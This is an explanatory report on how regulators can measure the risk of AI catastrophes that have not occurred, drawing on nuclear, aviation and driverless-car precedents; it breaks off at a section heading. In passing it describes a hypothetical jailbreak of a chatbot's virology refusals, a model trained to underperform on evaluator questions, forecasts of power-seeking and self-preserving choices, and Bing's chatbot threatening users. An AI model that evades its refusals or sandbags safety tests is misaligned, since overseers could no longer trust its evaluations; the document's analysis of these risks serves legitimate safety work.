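# Outcome reporting for AI catastrophes that have never happened

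## What can be reported when the disaster has never happened?

Outcome reporting means telling an overseer what results an activity has had, rather than what procedures its operators followed. For example, a car safety regulator can count the road deaths each year, divide them by the miles people drove, and see whether the rate fell after a new rule came in. The miles are the exposure, meaning the amount of activity in which an event could have occurred.

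No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale that laws on frontier AI aim to prevent, such as mass casualties or damage above a billion dollars. (Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI, which a few companies build at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.) Careful and reckless developers can therefore both truthfully report zero catastrophes to a regulator. Anyone who wants to judge developers by results needs a surrogate, which is a measure that stands in for an outcome too rare or too slow to observe.

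Regulators of pipelines, oil rigs and chemical plants have faced a milder version of this problem for decades. The Transportation Research Board's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a study by a committee of the US National Academies, warns that changes in the risk of rare disasters seldom show up in incident data. After a long period without a disaster, a regulator may wrongly conclude that its rules are working, and after a single disaster it may wrongly conclude that sound rules have failed. Before April 2010, many observers presumed that American offshore drilling rules worked well, and weeks before the Deepwater Horizon blowout President Obama said in a speech that new technology had made drilling significantly safer. The explosion killed 11 workers and put millions of barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. Offshore regulators could at least study that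 disaster afterwards, whereas overseers of frontier AI have no catastrophe to study.

### Results, prescribed means and management systems

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, sat on the committee that wrote the 2018 study. In *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2019), a presentation of the study's findings to pipeline officials, he sorts safety rules by whether they command an action (a means) or a result (an end), and by whether they aim at one contributor to the problem (micro) or at the problem as a whole (macro).

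| | Aimed at one contributor | Aimed at the whole problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Commands an action** | Prescriptive: install a particular type of valve | Management-based: set up and run a safety management program |
| **Commands a result** | Performance-based: keep sulfur dioxide emissions below a set level | General duty or liability: avoid a transportation accident |

The bottom row is regulation by outcome, and its two cells work very differently when disasters are rare. A general duty to avoid accidents targets the harm itself, but, as Coglianese points out, the regulator imposes consequences only after an event. A performance-based rule can apply earlier because it requires a result at some point on the path to the harm. One of Coglianese's examples is a rule that a building's owner must demonstrate the ability to get every occupant out within a set time. The owner can demonstrate this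 with a drill, which is a reasonable surrogate for a fire because many real fires have taught engineers how long people have to get out. There have been no AI catastrophes from which to set a comparable limit.

Management-based regulation avoids this problem. The firm must identify its own risks and then write, carry out and keep revising a plan to reduce them, and the regulator checks that it does so. Officials often call such rules "performance-based" because they leave firms a lot of freedom. The Transportation Research Board thinks that label is a mistake. A firm can comply fully with a management-based rule without demonstrating any safety result. The rule rests on a presumption that steady attention to risk makes disasters less likely, even where nobody can prove that it did.

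In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Colton Crum, a computer scientist at Notre Dame, recommend this kind of regulation for AI. Their main reason is AI's variety. Regulators write good general rules when the things they regulate are fairly stable and the causes of trouble are fairly well understood, and neither holds for AI. The label covers cars, social media feeds, hiring software and chatbots, which fail in unrelated ways, and a general-purpose model takes on new uses after its release. A regulator that tried to specify acceptable outputs in advance would have too many to cover, would struggle to define them, and often could not observe them from outside. Coglianese and Crum make an exception for narrow, well-defined tasks. An AI-assisted braking system can take the same test as any other brakes, and for driverless cars the paper cites an industry study based on insurance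 claims over 25.3 million miles.

Coglianese and Crum also concede the standard weakness of the approach: firms may go through the motions and produce plans that change nothing. Their remedy is continuing oversight, including audits by regulators or third parties. But an auditor who wants to know whether a plan works, and not just whether it exists, has to ask about results. Their evidence for management-based rules also depends on results. Toxic air pollution was lower in states that required prevention planning, and foodborne illnesses fell after food producers had to adopt safety plans. The case for management-based regulation of AI catastrophes therefore rests partly on analogy with fields where researchers could measure the results.

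### Proposals that stand or fall by results

The most ambitious outcome-based proposal for AI is the regulatory market. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from a dilemma. (Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins; Jack Clark works at the AI developer Anthropic.) Governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, while industry bodies that have the knowledge lack the democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Their solution divides the work:

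- The government sets the outcomes it requires.
- It licenses private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits, to pursue those outcomes by whatever technical methods they can devise.
- AI developers must buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators compete for their business.
- The government audits the private regulators against the required outcomes.

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), the earlier version of the proposal, Clark and Hadfield state that a private regulator must demonstrate that its approach achieves the mandated outcomes to get and keep a license. The arrangement therefore works only if the government can tell a good private regulator from a bad one by looking at results.

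For many harms, the government could judge private regulators by their results. Hadfield and Clark's examples include how often a bank's system approves fraudulent transactions, how much illegal content appears online, and whether autonomous vehicles have a reasonably low incidence of accidents, all of which generate plenty of data. But suppose the required outcome is that no AI system helps anyone start a pandemic. Two private regulators, one strict and one lax, each oversee several developers, and after three years both report zero pandemics. The government has no results-based reason to withdraw either license, and developers have every reason to move to the lax regulator if it is cheaper and less trouble. Competition, which was supposed to raise the quality of regulation, would then lower it. The two regulators' results would differ only after a catastrophe, when it would be too late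 to prevent it by withdrawing a license.

Hadfield and Clark do not claim that regulatory markets will work in all circumstances, and they allow for outcomes in the form of principles as well as metrics. A government could, for instance, adopt a risk threshold, which limits the estimated probability and severity of the harm itself. This leaves open who makes the estimate and from what evidence, and with no catastrophes on record, the evidence has to come from surrogates. A Transportation Research Board committee encourages regulators to collect data on near misses and other precursors, but cautions that such data may not track the risk of major accidents closely enough to support enforceable requirements. If that is true of pipelines, which have a long accident history, the problem is unlikely to be easier for AI.

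American legislatures have taken up the idea as "independent verification organizations", which are state-approved private bodies that assess AI systems. California's SB 813 is instructive because its wording changed so much on the way to becoming law. In the original plan, according to *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast* from Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored the bill, government bodies would set the safety outcomes, competing private certifiers would write and enforce the detailed standards, and companies that complied would gain protection from liability. By June 2026 the bill no longer included the liability protection, but it still referred to outcomes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the June version, describes verifiers who have expertise in judging whether systems "achieve demonstrable outcomes" and who can verify that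 a system has reached, and will maintain, an appropriate level of risk.

Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026, but the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), omits that language. A verifier now needs demonstrated expertise in assessing risks and identifying the metrics for doing so. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and a state agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for approving them. Developers don't have to hire a verifier. Each verifier must report annually to the legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but doesn't have to show that anything became safer. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a registry of AI auditors. Both laws define the audits they cover as assessments of internal controls, processes or systems, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). In Coglianese's terms, California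 first aimed for the bottom row of the table but enacted a law that belongs in the top one. Technology trade associations opposed the bill throughout, so the difficulty of measuring outcomes may not be the reason for the change.

Other jurisdictions have moved more cautiously or less far:

- Connecticut has enacted a voluntary pilot in which verifiers assess products against safety standards that the state sets, as Fathom describes it. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* adds that the state may approve up to five verifiers, and that their certification would help a company in court without shielding it entirely.
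- Virginia has only ordered a study. The legislation that its governor signed in April 2026, Fathom (2026) reports, directs a state commission to evaluate the idea.
- In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would oblige the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers. These would audit the developers' risk-management efforts, which again is a check on means.

An AI Frontiers essay objects to all of these proposals for a different reason, which is that developers would choose and pay the bodies that certify them. The lack of outcome data makes that conflict of interest worse. Food poisoning eventually exposes a lenient restaurant inspector, but there may be no comparable evidence against a lenient verifier of catastrophic risk until a catastrophe happens. The essay instead proposes compulsory liability insurance, which would put insurers' own money at stake.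 That improves the incentive, but insurers would still have to set a price for an event with no claims history.

### From hazard to harm

When a catastrophe has never happened, reports can cover the sequence of things that would have to happen before it. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, divide that sequence into four stages. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm but has not yet produced an event. A situation arises when the hazard meets the outside world. An event that follows is a near miss if it could have caused serious harm but did not, and a harm event if it did. Wei and Heim offer these as working definitions, and when they wrote, the field had not agreed on what counts as an AI "incident".

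A made-up example shows how the stages connect. A company trains a chatbot that is capable enough in virology to guide a novice toward producing a dangerous pathogen. The company also trains it to refuse requests for such help, but a certain style of questioning gets around the refusals. That flaw is the hazard, and it exists before anyone has exploited it. The company then releases the chatbot to millions of people, which creates the situation. One user finds the flaw, obtains the instructions and orders the genetic material. The supplier screens the order, becomes suspicious and refuses to ship, which makes this a near miss. If the supplier had filled the order and the user had succeeded in the laboratory, the result could have been an outbreak, which would be the harm event.

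An overseer could collect something at each stage of this story, and there are four main candidates to stand in for the missing catastrophe.

**The clean record**, at the far end of the path, is the count of outbreaks, which is zero. It may be reported relative to exposure, such as months of service or millions of conversations.

A **precursor** is an earlier event or condition that forms the first part of a known path to a catastrophe. For AI, each time a user gets past a model's refusals on a virology question might count as one. A precursor can be recognized only if someone has already mapped the path, so an overseer who counts only recognized precursors will miss a disaster that develops in another way.

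**Near misses**, such as the blocked order, lie between the precursors and the harm. A single event can be both a near miss and a precursor, and the difference is mostly in what an analyst asks about it. An analyst who calls it a near miss records that it could have ended badly, while one who treats it as a precursor tries to estimate how likely that was. This estimate is the conditional probability of catastrophe, meaning the chance that the event would have ended in disaster given which safeguards were still working. The event was far more alarming if the supplier's screening was the only barrier left than if three others stood behind it.

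**Capability thresholds** come before all of this. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which its developer must add safeguards or stop. In the example, the developer would test the chatbot's knowledge of virology before release and would need to add stronger protections if it scored above the threshold. This can be done before anyone has misused the model, but the score only measures what the model could contribute to a disaster. It doesn't measure who would want to cause one or how well the safeguards hold.

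The clean record is a lagging indicator, which measures harm that has already happened. The other candidates are meant to be leading indicators, which change before harm occurs, but whether a given number does so is a factual question. A law or policy also has to place its reporting trigger, the condition that obliges a developer to report an event, somewhere on the path to harm. If only harm triggers a report, the overseer in the example never hears about the blocked order.

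### Four tests of a substitute

**Does the measure move with the risk?** *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that the law uses proxies all the time, and that this becomes a problem when a proxy stops tracking what it represents. Its example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, on the assumption that more computation in training meant more dangerous ability. In September 2024, the month in which the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending longer on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Ability had risen without a matching rise in training computation. The measure can also rise when the risk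 has not. Reports of users getting past a chatbot's refusals could double because twice as many people use it, so the count is hard to interpret without knowing how much the chatbot was used.

**Does the measure change early enough?** A warning is useful only if it leaves time to act, and the time needed depends on who is acting. The police could act on the blocked order in the example that afternoon, but a legislature could do very little with it if the next attempt came a month later. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that much of the value of frontier AI regulation lies in gathering evidence before clearly dangerous properties emerge, and that such properties are likely to appear during training. A measure that begins at public release would be too late for those properties.

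Honest reporting requires people who can observe an event and are willing to disclose it. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91 percent of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, so no single party could hide much by staying silent. By contrast, when a user persuades a chatbot to do something it had refused to do, the only record may be in the developer's own logs. People who can observe an event may also be unwilling to report it. Wei and Heim observe that people stop volunteering reports to an agency that may fine them for what they disclose, and that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and punishment.

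**Does the measure stay informative once it becomes a target?** This can fail even if everyone reports honestly. Coglianese lists "teaching to the test" among the drawbacks of performance-based rules. A building owner can rehearse the occupants for the day of the evacuation drill, and a developer can train a model to do badly on the specific virology questions an evaluator asks. In both cases the reported number is accurate, but it no longer shows how a real evacuation would go or how much virology the model knows. The Transportation Research Board sees a role for precursor data in monitoring whether rules have any effect and in helping firms assess themselves, even where the data are too weak to support enforcement. A measure could work well for those purposes and lose its value once a penalty depended on it. That would be a problem for regulatory markets, where a private regulator's license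 is supposed to depend on such a measure.

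## How much does a record without catastrophe prove?

A record without catastrophe is the easiest surrogate to report, because every developer already has one. It provides some evidence about risk, since an AI industry that caused a catastrophe every month would have caused one by now. The strength of that evidence depends on how much exposure the record covers.

### The rule of three

Suppose every AI model in service has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and what happens with one model has no bearing on the others. One model gets through one year cleanly with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* is the number of model-years (a model-year is one model in service for one year), all of them pass cleanly with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By the usual convention, a statistician rules out any value of *p* that would have given the observed record less than a 5% chance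 of happening. The highest risk that survives is the solution of

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Take the natural logarithm of both sides. The right side becomes about −3. The left side becomes *n* × ln(1 − *p*), which is very close to −*np* when *p* is small. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Now imagine 20 frontier models that have each run for three years without a catastrophe. Together they have 60 clean model-years, which rule out, at 95% confidence, only yearly risks above about 3/60, or 5% per model. That is a weak assurance, because twenty models with a 5% risk each would cause one catastrophe a year on average. Smaller risks take far longer to exclude:

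| Yearly risk per model to rule out | Clean model-years needed | Years needed with 20 models |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 3 |
| 1% | 300 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 150 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 30,000 | 1,500 |

Even these figures depend on the models being independent. If all 20 learned from similar data by similar methods and share an undiscovered flaw, running them side by side for three years may yield little more evidence than running one of them. Three clean model-years rule out only risks above 63%. (The 3/*n* shortcut breaks down for such a small *n*, so this figure comes from solving the equation exactly.)

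### Starting beliefs

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the risk, but people usually want to know how likely it is that the risk is high. They can calculate this with Bayes' rule if they can say how likely they thought each hypothesis was beforehand. They multiply that prior probability by the probability of what actually happened if the hypothesis were true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

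Take someone who thinks that the AI industry as a whole runs a yearly risk of catastrophe of either 10% or 0.1%, and who is torn evenly between the two. Three clean years then go by. If the risk was 10%, the chance of that was 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 0.729. If it was 0.1%, the chance was 0.999<sup>3</sup>, or 0.997. The new belief in the higher figure is

(0.5 × 0.729) / (0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.997) ≈ 0.42

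Three years without a catastrophe lower this person's belief in the alarming hypothesis from 50% to 42%, and their estimate of next year's risk from about 5% to 4.3%. Lowering that belief to 5% would take about 28 years without a catastrophe. If the two candidate annual risks had been 1% and 0.1%, three years without a catastrophe would have lowered belief in the higher one from 50% to 49%.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a simple formula for someone with no prior view of the failure rate. After a system has run for some period without failing, that person should give it an even chance of running for the same period again without failing. After three years without an AI catastrophe, they would therefore put the chance of another three at 50%. The person in the previous example would put it at 88% from the same record.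 Most of the difference comes from what each believed at the start, and a short clean record does very little to reduce it.

### Ranking developers, and systems that keep changing

Clean records also can't show which developers are more dangerous than others. An overseer might need only that comparison, not the absolute level of risk. Suppose developer A runs a 1% risk of catastrophe each year and developer B runs a 0.01% risk. A is a hundred times more dangerous, yet there is a 97% chance that both finish three years with clean records, and A would on average operate for a century before its first catastrophe. A government choosing between a strict and a lax private regulator in a regulatory market has the same problem.

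Dividing by exposure can make these comparisons less fair, though it normally makes them fairer. Suppose A has had ten models in service for three years and B has had one for the same period. The 95% upper limit on yearly risk per model is then about 10% for A and 63% for B. A, the careless developer, looks safer because it has had more models in service.

All of this assumes that *p* stays the same from year to year. AI developers often replace their models, connect them to new tools and find new users for them, so much of a clean record comes from systems that are no longer in use. Littlewood and Strigini worried about much smaller changes, because a programmer who repairs one fault may introduce another, and there is no limit to how bad the new fault could be. They see no way to become confident in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time and watch for failures.

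A developer's good track record with earlier products is only limited evidence that its next one will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this. If *n* products out of *n* have succeeded and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe models in a row, there would still be about one chance in twelve that the eleventh is unsafe. They consider even this optimistic, because it treats the new product as a typical member of the same family, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. The formula also counts a product as a success only if it met its reliability requirement, and ten AI models that haven't yet caused a catastrophe may not have met theirs.

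*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the space shuttle Challenger as an example of people reading too much into such a record. Challenger had nine successful launches before the one in 1986 that destroyed it, and those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. By the 95% calculation, nine successful launches are compatible with a 28% chance of disaster on each.

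### The classic limits on testing

Engineers who certify aircraft software faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for critical equipment in airliners is a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculated how long a laboratory would have to run software to check that it has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With one copy on test, the first failure would take 1.1 million years to appear on average. With ten copies, about as many as a laboratory can usually afford, it would take 114,000 years, and even with 10,000 copies it would take 114 years.

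Each further gain in a program's reliability takes more testing than the one before, because frequent bugs turn up first and rare ones last. In data on some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults produced an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Engineers can try to save testing time with reliability growth models, which fit a curve to a program's falling failure rate as programmers find and fix its faults, and then extend the curve. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. But the fitted curve implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation standard, and that the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

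Fast testing partly solves this problem. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives only one input a day in use, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. This was little use to them because flight controls process ten or more inputs every second. It matters more for AI, since testers can question a language model automatically and on many computers at once. By 2011, cheap computing had made very extensive simulated testing feasible for other software too. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, that testers then have to trust both the simulated environment and whatever decides if each output is correct. Judging outputs is a serious problem for AI catastrophes, because it is much harder to tell whether an answer would help someone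 build a weapon than whether an autopilot has set the right altitude.

These arguments don't set a fixed limit on what anyone can prove. Littlewood and Strigini complain that even friendly readers credited them with hard numerical limits they never proposed, and they call it absurd to apply the same limits to every system. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) reports at least one meaningful case in which engineers can quantify software reliability, but says this is unlikely to be practical in every case. Where it is practical, Ashmore adds, an engineer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

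Littlewood and Strigini also object to a convenient inference others drew from their work, that certifying software by good practice alone must be fine because nobody can demonstrate the billion-hour figure. Twenty years after that work, they found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices improve reliability. Management-based regulation of AI is open to the same criticism.

### Driverless cars and the value of frequent harm

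Driverless cars are an AI application for which data on some outcomes did eventually arrive. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated how far such cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

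That is the best case, with no deaths. If the cars killed people at about the rate human drivers do, estimating that rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Safer cars would have to drive even farther for an equally precise estimate.

*Automated Driving System Safety (2020)* criticizes the estimates of billions of miles from RAND and two companies because they rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. It proposes a method designed for zero to ten fatal crashes. The criticism doesn't affect the 275 million figure, because Kalra and Paddock derived it from an exact formula, the same one that underlies the rule of three.

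Injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, and Kalra and Paddock expected that a few million miles could settle whether driverless cars were at least as good as people at avoiding them. They were right that this would be the easier comparison. By the end of June 2026, the driverless taxi company Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human at the wheel in five metropolitan areas. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. These are the company's own comparisons, but it builds them on crash reports that it must file with the federal safety regulator, and outsiders can download the data. An outside analysis, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. (IIHS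 is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.)

A record of zero crashes is stronger evidence of safety when more crashes would have been expected, as Waymo's city-by-city figures for the period through March 2026 show. Waymo had no crashes with a serious injury or a death in either Atlanta or Los Angeles. In Atlanta, its cars had driven 5.4 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 29% chance of recording none, so the Atlanta record proves very little. In Los Angeles, the cars had driven 51.8 million miles, over which human drivers would have had nearly eight such crashes. An equally dangerous fleet would have had roughly one chance in 2,000 of recording none, so the Los Angeles record is much stronger evidence. Nobody can calculate an expected number of AI catastrophes in the same way, because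 there is no established human or historical rate to multiply by the exposure.

Minor harm provides useful evidence much sooner. On those same 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo's cars had about 5 crashes in which someone reported an injury, against about 36 for human drivers, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

Yet Waymo publishes no separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Whether low injury rates also guarantee low death rates is an empirical question, as it is when people compare airlines. The company's figures also combine many versions of its software, because splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics. Waymo relies on a separate review before deployment to decide whether a new version is safe to release. Even with the best outcome record in AI, then, approving the next system depends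 on other kinds of evidence.

### Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

The Waymo comparison works because injuries are frequent. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics for events more extreme than any in the sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. This is possible because, in many kinds of data, the largest values become rarer in a regular pattern as they increase, so a curve fitted to the biggest observed floods can be extended to bigger ones.

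Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to AI in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A company might test a model with 1,000 attempts to extract dangerous instructions, see 1,000 refusals, and then release it to users who will make millions of attempts. By the rule of three, the 1,000 refusals rule out only failure rates above 0.3%. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so even a question it nearly always refuses has a small chance of getting a harmful answer. The researchers call this chance the question's elicitation probability. Measuring it for each of the 1,000 attempts shows that some were much closer to failure than others, even though the model refused them all.

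The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each test question.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and plot the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least that high against the score. In the tail, theory predicts roughly a straight line, ln(share) = *a*ψ + *b*.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of questions expected after release, and convert the score at that point back into a probability.

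Some invented numbers show what the straight line implies. Suppose the most dangerous question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10<sup>−8</sup>, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10<sup>−4</sup>. The tenfold increase in questions halves the exponent. If the pattern holds, the probability will be 10<sup>−2</sup> for the most dangerous question in 10,000 and 10<sup>−1</sup>, or one in ten, for the most dangerous in 100,000. A tester who tried only the first 100 questions would have seen no failures and, without the extrapolation, no sign that larger sets would produce them.

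Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written questions for each. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 questions and compared them with what happened in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The predicted probability for the most dangerous question was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some forecasts were badly wrong, and the average miss was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, missed by a factor of about 250 on average. Underestimating the danger gives a developer false comfort, and the simpler method did so in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the extreme value method.

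Most of these tests took a shortcut and measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. In a smaller and more realistic trial, the researchers repeatedly sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst question would succeed more than half the time. The method also predicted fairly well how often models would choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions, although these choices may not match a model's behavior in open-ended work.

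The test is especially useful to an overseer because a developer can repeat it on every new model before release, without relying on exposure built up by older systems. But the longest extrapolation that Jones and colleagues checked covered three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 test questions to the billions that deployed models receive each day requires at least six. They expect the trend to continue that far but haven't tested it. They also assume that users after release ask the same sorts of questions as the testers did, but a determined attacker would adapt to the model's defenses. The tester must also already know which behavior to look for. The forecast covers a hazard, such as a model giving out synthesis instructions, but not the steps from there to an outbreak. Estimates built from precursors are meant to cover those steps.

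### Should policy wait for evidence of harm?

If a few years without a catastrophe leave risks of 1% and 0.01% almost equally believable, a government has to decide whether to regulate before it knows more. Advocates of "evidence-based AI policy" would require strong evidence before adopting strict rules. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, for instance, he said that regulation must be based on empirical evidence and science.

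A record without catastrophe can't show whether AI is safe or dangerous, which gives sceptics of early regulation a better argument than "nothing bad has happened yet". A rule that would be well justified if the yearly risk were 1% might be a waste if it were 0.01%. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, consider estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence meaningless because no past data exist to calibrate them. On this view, a regulator who acts on such an estimate imposes real costs based on someone's prior beliefs.

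Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, that risk management requires some knowledge of the possible outcomes. Generative AI keeps changing, and people use it within social systems that nobody fully understands, so many of its harms are unknowable in advance and no rule written beforehand can prevent them. Howell accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and recommends rules for specific uses, along with insurance and other ways to compensate people after they are harmed.

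Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence policymakers are waiting for won't arrive by itself, because the companies that hold most of it have reasons to keep it private. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers routinely advise firms against writing down the dangers they find, since the documents may turn up in court. The available evidence is also skewed toward harms that are easy to measure and have happened before, unlike an unprecedented catastrophe. Casper and colleagues also say that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by demanding more proof. This historical comparison is the weakest part of their case, because it leaves out warnings that turned out to be false.

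Casper and colleagues' strongest point is their distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and they accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone it. But they argue that ignorance is a reason to adopt process regulation, which governs how developers work. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence without presupposing any particular risk, including registration of frontier models, independent risk assessments, monitoring after release, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. They also address the objection that this is a slippery slope toward heavier rules, answering that such rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers to adopt them.

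Much of the sceptics' case survives this reply, but only as a case against substantive rules. Howell argues that nobody can prevent unknowable harms, but that is no reason to leave knowable hazards unreported. Compensation is also a poor remedy for a catastrophe that kills the people it should compensate or costs more than any insurer can pay. Casper and colleagues have shown how to get more evidence, but not how much of it would justify stopping a developer. Registration and incident reports would produce data on hazards and near misses, which can justify a strict rule only to the extent that they track the risk of catastrophe. Someone who rejects all such surrogates and requires observed catastrophes before limiting what developers may build could not support a limit until a catastrophe had happened.

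## How can a near-accident be turned into a probability of disaster?

Precursor analysis assigns each near-accident a conditional probability of catastrophe. Analysts can then distinguish a year in which every safeguard worked from a year in which only the last one did, even though the number of catastrophes is zero in both.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's nuclear plants, has turned near-accidents into probabilities of disaster since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor program. The disaster in its calculations is severe damage to a reactor's core. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so if cooling stops for long enough, the fuel overheats and can melt. Core damage is a clearly defined stage on the way to a catastrophe, though a containment building still stands between the core and the public.

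### From an event report to a number

The program's models have become far more detailed since 1979, but the analysis still has four basic steps:

1. Plants must by law report safety-related mishaps to the NRC. Reviewers at Idaho National Laboratory check each report against a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside electricity or a failure of emergency cooling equipment. The list includes a catch-all for anything else that, in a reviewer's experience, could have led to core damage.
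2. An analyst places each remaining event on an event tree. This is a diagram that begins with a mishap and splits in two at each safeguard, with one branch for success and one for failure.
3. The analyst gives every safeguard that actually failed, or was out of service, a failure probability of 1. The others keep their usual failure probabilities.
4. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each path that ends in core damage, then adds the paths together.

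As an example with invented numbers, suppose a storm cuts off a reactor's outside electricity. The plant has two emergency diesel generators, each with a 2% chance of failing, and a steam-driven pump that can cool the core without them and has a 5% chance of failing. If all three fail, there is a 10% chance that the operators can't restore power in time. The chance of core damage is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 2 in a million. If one generator actually failed during the storm, the analyst replaces its 0.02 with 1, and the chance of core damage becomes 1 in 10,000, which is 50 times higher, even though the core is undamaged in both cases.

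In 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to both reactors at the North Anna plant in Virginia while one reactor's steam-driven pump was out of service for testing. A diesel generator at the other reactor then failed. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) puts the chance of core damage at 3 in 10,000.

Often a safeguard is broken but nothing happens that requires it. A routine test might reveal that a generator has been broken for six months. The analyst then calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage over that time. If the invented plant loses outside power once every 25 years, it had a 2% chance of losing it during those six months. The fault therefore added about 0.02 × 1 in 10,000, or 2 in a million, to the chance of core damage.

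Because duration matters so much, an alarming fault can get a modest score. In 1980, a reactor at Browns Ferry in Alabama failed to shut down properly on command. The NRC's analysts put the chance of core damage at only about 3 in 10,000, mainly because the shutdown system had worked a fairly short time before. Minogue (1983), in *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, still considered the event an important precursor. (Robert Minogue was then the NRC's director of research.)

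An event counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million. At 1 in 1,000 or more, it is a significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains that the lower threshold can be higher than 1 in a million when a mishap shuts down a reactor, because the analyst compares the event with a permanent loss of that plant's normal cooling. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana scored 6 in a million. Waterford's threshold was 18 in a million, so the fire didn't count, although two events elsewhere that year counted with scores of 3 and 4 in a million. The number of precursors therefore depends on the threshold as well as on the risk.

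### Ten precursors in 2024

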